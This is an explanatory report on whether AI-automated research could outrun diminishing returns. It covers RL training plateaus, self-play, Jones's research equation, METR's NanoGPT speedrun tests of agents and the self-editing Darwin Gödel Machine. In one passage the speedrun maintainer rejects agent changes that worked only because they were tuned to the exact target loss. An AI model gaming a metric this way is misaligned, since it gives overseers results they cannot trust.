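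Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder to explore than Go. There are far more possible sentences than possible moves, and most departures from what a pretrained model would write are nonsense. The model therefore generates mostly text that was already likely, and training can reward only what the model generates.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the trained model's advantage comes mostly from a small share of its decisions. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens (words or pieces of words) differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base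 model open with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent of the gain by itself.

So the base model could already carry out most of the steps, but it was poor at choosing a good line of reasoning. The 4 percent of tokens that were substituted had a disproportionate effect because each one changed everything written after it. When Zhang and colleagues committed the base model to its own first choice at the same places, most of the extra benefit disappeared.

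One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. A later project, ProRL, trained for thousands of steps and reported that the model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not. Another reply is that an average can hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

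Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so training could push the model away from its failed attempts even without a success to imitate. Their full method raised the share solved within 256 attempts on one 30-problem competition from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of only three problems.

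The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled everything the model had learned beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding only the correct final letter. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the answer's length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

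Reinforcement learning made such problems solvable within 16 attempts. The model first became more reliable at applying single rules and then began to merge them. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". A simpler method that imitated successful answers improved faster at first but levelled off because it also copied the invalid steps in those answers. Reinforcement learning suppressed many of these steps because they were also common in failed attempts. The main result held for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits.

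In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training most often raised accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the base model could rarely do, the same trained models improved on both measures. Accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. They also sorted answers to 240 questions by the strategy used. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies.

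On balance, ordinary training on math problems seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, while reinforcement learning can build new procedures when the model already has the parts and can occasionally assemble them. The difference matters less than the dispute suggests, because greater reliability on short steps can let a model complete a long task often enough for the check to start rewarding it. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time completes a ten-step task once in ten billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it in 35 percent of attempts. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the far larger systems behind the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

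### Models that set their own problems

If a fixed set of problems runs out, a model can write new ones. *Learning to Play* and the AlphaGo papers describe programs whose opponents automatically give them new problems of the right difficulty, but a language model needs a reward for writing such problems.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes systems that set that reward in different ways. In Absolute Zero, the model writes tasks as programs. Running the code gives the correct answer and helps determine whether the task is worth learning from. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the challenger, writes math questions for another copy, the solver. The challenger gets more reward when the solver is uncertain and loses reward for repeating itself. The solver is most uncertain when its attempts at a question disagree, so these questions fall near the top row of the table above, where almost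 every group of answers is useful.

Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, since a solver may also give inconsistent answers because a question is ambiguous or has no answer. An outside check on the questions helps. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimisation problem in words, its mathematical form, and the code that solves it. It is then given only the words and has to reconstruct the rest. Conventional optimisation software solves the equations. As the model improves, easy problems lose their training value, which pushes it to write harder ones.

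In formal mathematics, one model can similarly propose conjectures while another tries to prove them and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists theorem proving among the areas where self-play works remarkably well, along with other tasks that a program can check.

Checking the answers doesn't ensure that the problems are worth solving. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that a challenger rewarded only for difficulty may write near-duplicate or malformed tasks, and adds penalties for both. A model can make a math problem harder just by using longer numbers, whereas a Go player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better. Copies of a language model that talk to each other for many turns also drift towards the same few kinds of conversation, whatever the starting topic. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* says self-set curricula have to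 resist this loss of variety.

Several newer systems get their variety from outside the model. SPICE writes its questions from documents, and R-Few uses a small set of human-labelled examples to guide both the questions and the training. *Learning What to Practice* instead keeps a list of the solver's recurring errors and writes new questions about them. This aims practice at real weaknesses, but only those the existing questions have exposed.

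Some forms of self-play have a built-in limit. In SPIN, an early self-play method for language models, the model trains against its own previous version, using human-written answers as the standard. SPIN provably converges to the distribution of the human data, so the loop ends when the model's answers look like the human ones. Gains from such a loop should shrink, as they did for the spreadsheet-formula model in the first section.

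### Why gains still shrink with a perfect check

Training can become concentrated on problems the model has nearly mastered. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of math problems. The share of training weight on problems it already solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

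The fall happens because further training on a solved problem makes the model produce its most common solutions even more often and lose some of the rare ones that other problems need. Stopping after five passes, or skipping problems that the model already solves reliably, prevented much of this damage.

More attempts per problem can restart a loop that has stalled. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps of ProRL training and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its average math score rose from 61.7 to 62.9. When training continued with 16 attempts instead, the score rose to 62.1 and then fell to 62.0. More attempts help because they are more likely to include rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have a 1.6 percent chance of including a success and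 512 have a 40 percent chance. But 32 times as many attempts per problem raised the score by only about one point, which is also an example of diminishing returns.

A model can also get past a stall with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave five models 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after reinforcement learning without the solutions. Since the solutions came from a teacher, the result doesn't show that a loop could make the same progress without one.

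The overall course of this training tends to follow an S-curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits one to the score S that a model reaches after reinforcement learning with an amount of compute C. With the ceiling written as K, the curve is

S = S₀ + (K − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here S₀ is the starting score, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, and B is 1. It reaches 40 percent at C_mid. The next four doublings of compute add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 points.

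The ceiling depends on the training recipe. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which summarises more than 400,000 GPU-hours of these experiments, longer answers and larger batches of problems raise the ceiling but slow the early gains. A much larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that one recipe can lead early but finish lower than another, so a short trial can favour the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues found that curves fitted early in training predicted later results well in some domains and poorly in others.

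### From checked to unchecked work

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play for language models is limited to mathematics and coding because reliable automatic checks exist there. This limit would hardly matter if skills learned on checkable problems carried over to everything else.

Gains from training on math transfer to other tasks, but unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on the same 48,000 math problems, and both improved at math. Outside math and coding, the results varied widely, and on many tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not bring general improvement.

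Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. Training on mathematics improves performance on another task if that task needs a strategy that is also rewarded in mathematics, such as working through cases in order, and worsens it if the task needs a strategy that the training has made less likely. In their mathematical model, a task can become unsolvable because the AI no longer chooses the right strategy, even though it could still carry it out.

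The alternative is to build a substitute check for open-ended work. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger writes tasks based on documents, and a solver answers them. A fixed copy of the original model acts as judge, writing a marking scheme from the source document and grading the answers. The document gives the judge some outside information, but the judge never improves, so the loop can still plateau.

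Chan and colleagues think that whether a shortage of data will hold back AI progress depends mainly on how widely learning from fast, verifiable feedback generalises. In biology, feedback may have to come from experiments that are slower, noisier or more expensive. They argue that AI research is better placed because AI agents can quickly test a change to a system and measure whether it helped.

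## Why does each further research advance cost more?

A training loop's gains level off partly because its method stays the same. A research loop can find a better method, which can improve the model beyond its previous limit. But in most fields that economists have measured, each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard description of this problem in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks AI trends. The equation is

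dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology. In AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a model of given ability takes half as much compute to train.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ is the stepping-on-toes effect. It is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 41 percent.
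- β is the fishing-out effect, meaning how much harder new advances become to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, A grows without limit, but its growth rate falls, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and β is 1, the second takes two years, the third takes four, and ten doublings take 1,023 years. With the same first doubling, ten doublings take about 20 years if β is 0.2 and ten years if β is zero.

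To keep the growth rate steady, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. The exponent β/λ is 1/r, where r is the returns to research effort from the first section.

### Measuring the fishing-out effect

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to keep technologies improving. It defines research productivity as the output of new ideas, usually measured by a technology's growth rate, divided by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

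The best-known case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. This is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, according to reading-group slides with the same title, which halves productivity about every ten years.

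Other fields show a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan, research effort on corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton rose between 3-fold and 25-fold from 1960 to 2015, while yields grew at a steady or falling rate. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3 for heart disease and several cancers. It fell 41-fold for the whole US economy between the 1930s and the 2000s.

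r can be high even when research productivity has fallen sharply, because r also depends on how much progress the extra effort produced. While chip research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold. If λ is 1, then β is about 0.2 and r is nearly 5, so each doubling required only about 15 percent more researchers than the last. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.32, which means that keeping growth steady takes nearly nine times as much research each time productivity doubles. Epoch AI's estimate for the chess program Stockfish is 0.83, which implies 2.3 times as much research for each doubling.

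Even an r of 5 didn't make chips improve ever faster, because the chips didn't do the research themselves. Better chips helped their designers, but the industry still had to hire more designers.

### Do these figures measure ideas?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom et al.'s results depend on how an idea is defined. Productivity in chip research fell 18-fold if an idea is defined as a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if it is defined as a fixed number of added transistors.

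Both figures are consistent with Jones's equation. When λ is 1, each researcher's contribution to percentage growth is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A grows, while each researcher's contribution in transistors is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate question for their paper might be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is still the relevant one for an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to improve by large multiples.

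A more serious problem is that Bloom and colleagues measure ideas inconsistently across fields. They use percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields also rose linearly. When yields rise by the same amount each year, their percentage growth falls, so part of the measured decline in crop research productivity comes from the choice of scale.

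Counting researchers is difficult too. Bloom and colleagues' own calculations show that leaving out chip companies' research on other products reduces the 18-fold increase to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues add further assumptions, such as that the most talented engineers moved to software, under which chip ideas became twice as easy to find. They offer this only as an exercise, and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant.

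The figure for the whole economy is the least reliable. It measures innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In the United States, total factor productivity fell slightly between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Yet Bloom and colleagues need the economy-wide figure, because separate case studies can't show whether new fields make up for the decline in old ones.

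The evidence that established fields need growing effort to sustain exponential progress is fairly good, but it doesn't give a reliable value of β to apply to AI.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, drew a stronger conclusion from the same pattern in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries provide tools and knowledge for making more. The resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expected self-improving AI to run into similar bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

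Chollet had earlier modelled the cause in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). In his simulation, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrive one at a time, each able to put in the same total effort, and make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can within that limit. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially, so an AI that researched itself would slow towards a halt unless its computing resources grew exponentially.

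An exponential fits those three numbers poorly, because they fall by 61 percent and then by only 21 percent. The larger problem is that the model starts with a fixed stock of discoveries, which assumes that they will run out. Chollet answers that new fields also become harder to found, but he models them the same way, without data. His claim that science progresses linearly is also hard to test, because physics has no agreed unit of progress.

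Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, but attributed much of this to bureaucracy. He also pointed out that human brains don't grow to hold more knowledge, and that every new scientist has to learn from scratch because people can't copy knowledge between brains.

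Science has raised A in Jones's equation for centuries, but the brains that supply research effort, L, have changed little. Computers and better instruments have helped, but more research has mostly meant training and paying more scientists. In an automated research loop, a higher A directly produces more or better researchers. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β.

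Yudkowsky also doubts that the effect of adding people is a good guide to the effect of adding AI. He cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. The result suggests that λ is low for human groups. It might be higher for AI systems because they could share information faster, but copies of one model may produce the same ideas, which would lower λ.

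This reply shows that the history of science is a poor guide to automated research, but it doesn't show that automated research would have high returns.

### The apple-picking model

AI agents now do some research themselves, so their returns can be measured directly. Their progress often fits Jones's equation badly, because it describes technology by a single number and makes no distinction between easy improvements and hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

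s·e^(−aX − hY) + (1 − s)·e^(−hY).

Here s is the share of apples that agents can reach, while people can reach all of them. X is spending on agents, and Y is spending on people. The constants a and h are the rates at which agents and people, respectively, find apples per unit of spending.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds those five times as fast as people do for the same money (a = 0.5 and h = 0.1):

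| Units spent | Apples found by agents alone (percent) | Apples found by people alone (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 63.2 |

The agents find more apples in total than people would for the same spending, up to about 4.4 units. But it makes sense to switch to people after about 2 units, because from then on people find more apples with each additional dollar.

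Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add between about a week and a month of professional work to a well-optimised algorithm. Running the agent again would add much less, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. So even if one agent can match one person's work, two agents may not match two people's.

Most models of automated research predict that better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a one-time jump by making the improvements within its reach, and people then continue at their previous percentage rate. Frequent releases of new AI models could make these jumps look like smooth progress. The process becomes self-sustaining only if each generation's improvements extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous generation's improvements did. That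 depends on how many easy improvements remain just beyond the agents' current reach.

### What agents achieve for the money

In July, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. Below that budget, the agent achieves more improvement for the same money.

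METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

At first, contestants mainly borrowed known techniques, and each 1 percent improvement cost about $200 in labour. From about the 19th record onwards, each 1 percent cost an estimated $2,500. That estimate is rough. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent, and METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record.

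The effort needed for each further advance then stayed about the same while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their own tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that the effort would stay flat over a wider range. One halving is also too little to rule out a modest fishing-out effect, because a β of 0.2 would have raised the effort by only 15 percent, which such rough estimates could not detect.

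METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The newer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 would bring only about as much improvement as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

Opus 4.8 ended with a speedup of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. At $2,500 per 1 percent, people would have achieved about 4 percent for $10,000. The expenditure horizons depend heavily on that estimate of human cost:

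| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks better software around the models would make the same improvements cheaper, but probably wouldn't lead to much larger ones. Stronger models might, but The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

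The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and called it "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted about 70 percent of their changes. Those he rejected included tricks that worked only because they were tuned to the exact target loss. But he praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reach the chips, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

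An agent consists of a model and software that gives the model tools and instructions and manages its attempts at a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves the software but not the model. It starts with one coding agent, which examines its failures on a set of programming tasks and edits its own code. The system tests each new version and archives those that work. It chooses which versions to modify next from the whole archive, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one.

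Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the researchers kept the same agent writing the edits throughout, the gains tapered off sooner and the final score was lower. So the improved agents seemed better at making further improvements, probably because editing an agent's code is a programming task.

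The early gains may be large because the first agent had only simple tools, which left many easy improvements. Better software helps the agent only as far as the unchanged model can use it. Further progress requires improving the model too, which means slower and more expensive experiments.

### From narrow optimisation to research as a whole

These tests all have a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate quickly, but much of AI research has neither. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do relatively well at improving prompts and surrounding software, where trying an idea takes little compute. They expect agents to do relatively badly at pretraining, where it can take a lot of compute to learn whether a change works at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI may get much better at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement the research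 loop requires. The parts that AI can't speed up would then limit the pace of the whole loop.

Results from a small contest may not carry over to large models either. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, and some tricks help only at that size. But the contest also produced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, which cut the contest's training time by 21 percent. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

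A person invented Muon. In April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's first 77 records by how deep the idea behind each one was. An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of them, and none of those four relied on a deep idea, though one agent found a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents are worse at finding deep ideas, especially since most recent human contributions were also fairly shallow.

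Most of the speedup also came from shallow and moderate changes, which together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper changes contributed a further factor of about 1.5. If the same is true of AI research generally, agents that find only easy improvements could still speed it up a lot. But some easy improvements depend on difficult work done elsewhere. For example, one shallow record made training 30 percent faster by adopting FlexAttention, a software library that other engineers first had to design and build.

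## When would automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Other industries have kept growth steady by hiring more researchers. If AI systems did all the research, research effort would rise each time they improved, even without hiring. Progress would then speed up if effort grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of each advance.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A measure how efficiently the chips run them. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then L = cA, where c is the amount of compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

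dA/dt = δ·(cA)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, δ·c^λ·A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but his other values of r differ from this report's. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 by this report's definition and 1.1 by his.

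In that example, each doubling of A makes the next one take 41 percent longer for the same number of researchers, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, and twice as many researchers together make progress 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6). The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/1.52 as long as the last one, or about 7 percent less time. If λ is 0.4 instead, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.32 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 7 percent longer.

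If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this long:

| Doublings completed | Next doubling, AI researchers, λ = 0.6 (months) | Next doubling, AI researchers, λ = 0.4 (months) | Next doubling, fixed human workforce (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 17 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 17 | 68 |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 384 |
| 33 | 1.2 | 118 | over a million |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns, since β is always 0.5. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen despite the fishing-out effect, provided research effort grows fast enough to outweigh it.

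Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though the doubling took more work. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, because two systems would need the same two months to write them.

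An r above 1 doesn't guarantee fast acceleration. In the λ = 0.6 column, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value only after about 33 doublings. That takes more than 13 years and requires a ten-billion-fold rise in A, which may not be physically possible. How fast growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is only their ratio. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises tenfold after 20 doublings.

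Progress could still be fast for a while if r is below 1, because full automation would bring a large one-time increase in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. The same improvement would take two and a half years at the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimate for recent software progress.

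### How research can restart a stalled training loop

In the earlier example of a closed loop, training with an unchanging judge levelled off at a score of 70. If researchers built a verifier that could pick out answers scoring 85, the same loop could continue to 85, even if the model's own judgement did not improve.

Automated researchers could also supply new training data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest that AI systems could verify and filter data, write more varied problems, and help build the environments in which models practise. Some researchers think that better data accounts for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress. If so, better algorithms alone might not sustain the research loop, but automated work on data could. A new network design could also raise the plateau, by letting a model learn patterns that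 its predecessor could not represent.

Progress would then look like a series of S-curves, with each new recipe starting a climb towards a higher ceiling. Whether the climbs came faster and faster would depend on how much research each new recipe took, compared with how much the improved models could do.

Improvements of this kind are hard to express as a value of A. If an old recipe levels off at 60 percent on some test, no amount of compute will get it to 65, so a new recipe that reaches 65 has no measurable efficiency gain at that score. Forethought counts a new capability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to measure how much a capability adds.

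### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing past software progress with the human effort behind it. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r is 2.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the first of the estimates used in this debate. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed change and record how much Elo it gains. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests. According to Epoch AI, this gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still plausible.

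They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. For each field, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. All four central estimates were above 1, ranging from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for SAT solvers, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the chess data are much better.

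Eth and Davidson started from these figures and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of 4. The efficiency data leave out better fine-tuning and surrounding software, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities, which might plausibly do the same. After allowing for these, their best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4. But AI researchers had more computing power every year over the period the data cover, so they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for research on fixed hardware. Both the upward and downward adjustments are largely matters of judgement, and they affect the result as much as the data do.

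Ho and Whitfill updated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added one for language models, again measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central values of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. Only the language-model estimate had a 90 percent interval entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from a rapid slowdown to a strong acceleration.

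They also proposed a second method for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold, whereas counting papers in the same field gave a value about twice as high, which is above it.

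Cunningham and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Their result depends heavily on the measure of efficiency. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple each year, those rates give r values of 0.37 and 2.1.

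| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | not given |
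| Forethought | AI software, hardware growing | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | AI software, hardware fixed | not given | 0.5 to 2 |

The range for Stockfish is a 95 percent interval, those for computer vision and language models are 90 percent intervals, and Forethought's are best guesses.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly fully automated research might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and the growth rate rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

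They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they say the evidence is limited. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows the research. It also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research, which would shorten the first doubling.

But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when Jones's equation normally allows at most a twofold gain. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that exponents above 1 are unrealistic, but hope the data can still give a reasonable value for the ratio r, even though they can't determine λ and β separately.

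That may be good enough for asking whether progress would accelerate, but the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β. The same r and the same first doubling give quite different times for other values of λ:

| λ | β | Time until the growth rate has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months |

Even three years would be a dramatic acceleration, so the unrealistic λ affects the timing more than the conclusion. The conclusion depends on whether r is above 1 when compute is fixed.

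### Why the data can't settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think their own estimates are too weak to show whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Counting only papers on language models misses useful work in other fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute also misses academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of the big companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

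Researchers have an average growth rate for software efficiency but no reliable year-by-year record, so they have to assume that progress was steady, though it may have sped up when models learned to reason at length before answering.

Another problem is that the existing estimates for language models mostly use the efficiency of training them. Chan and colleagues point out that research effort rises in exact proportion to A only if A measures the efficiency of running models. Better training methods make AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous, and it isn't clear how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, the usual estimates understate the effect of greater capability. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would point to a lower r.

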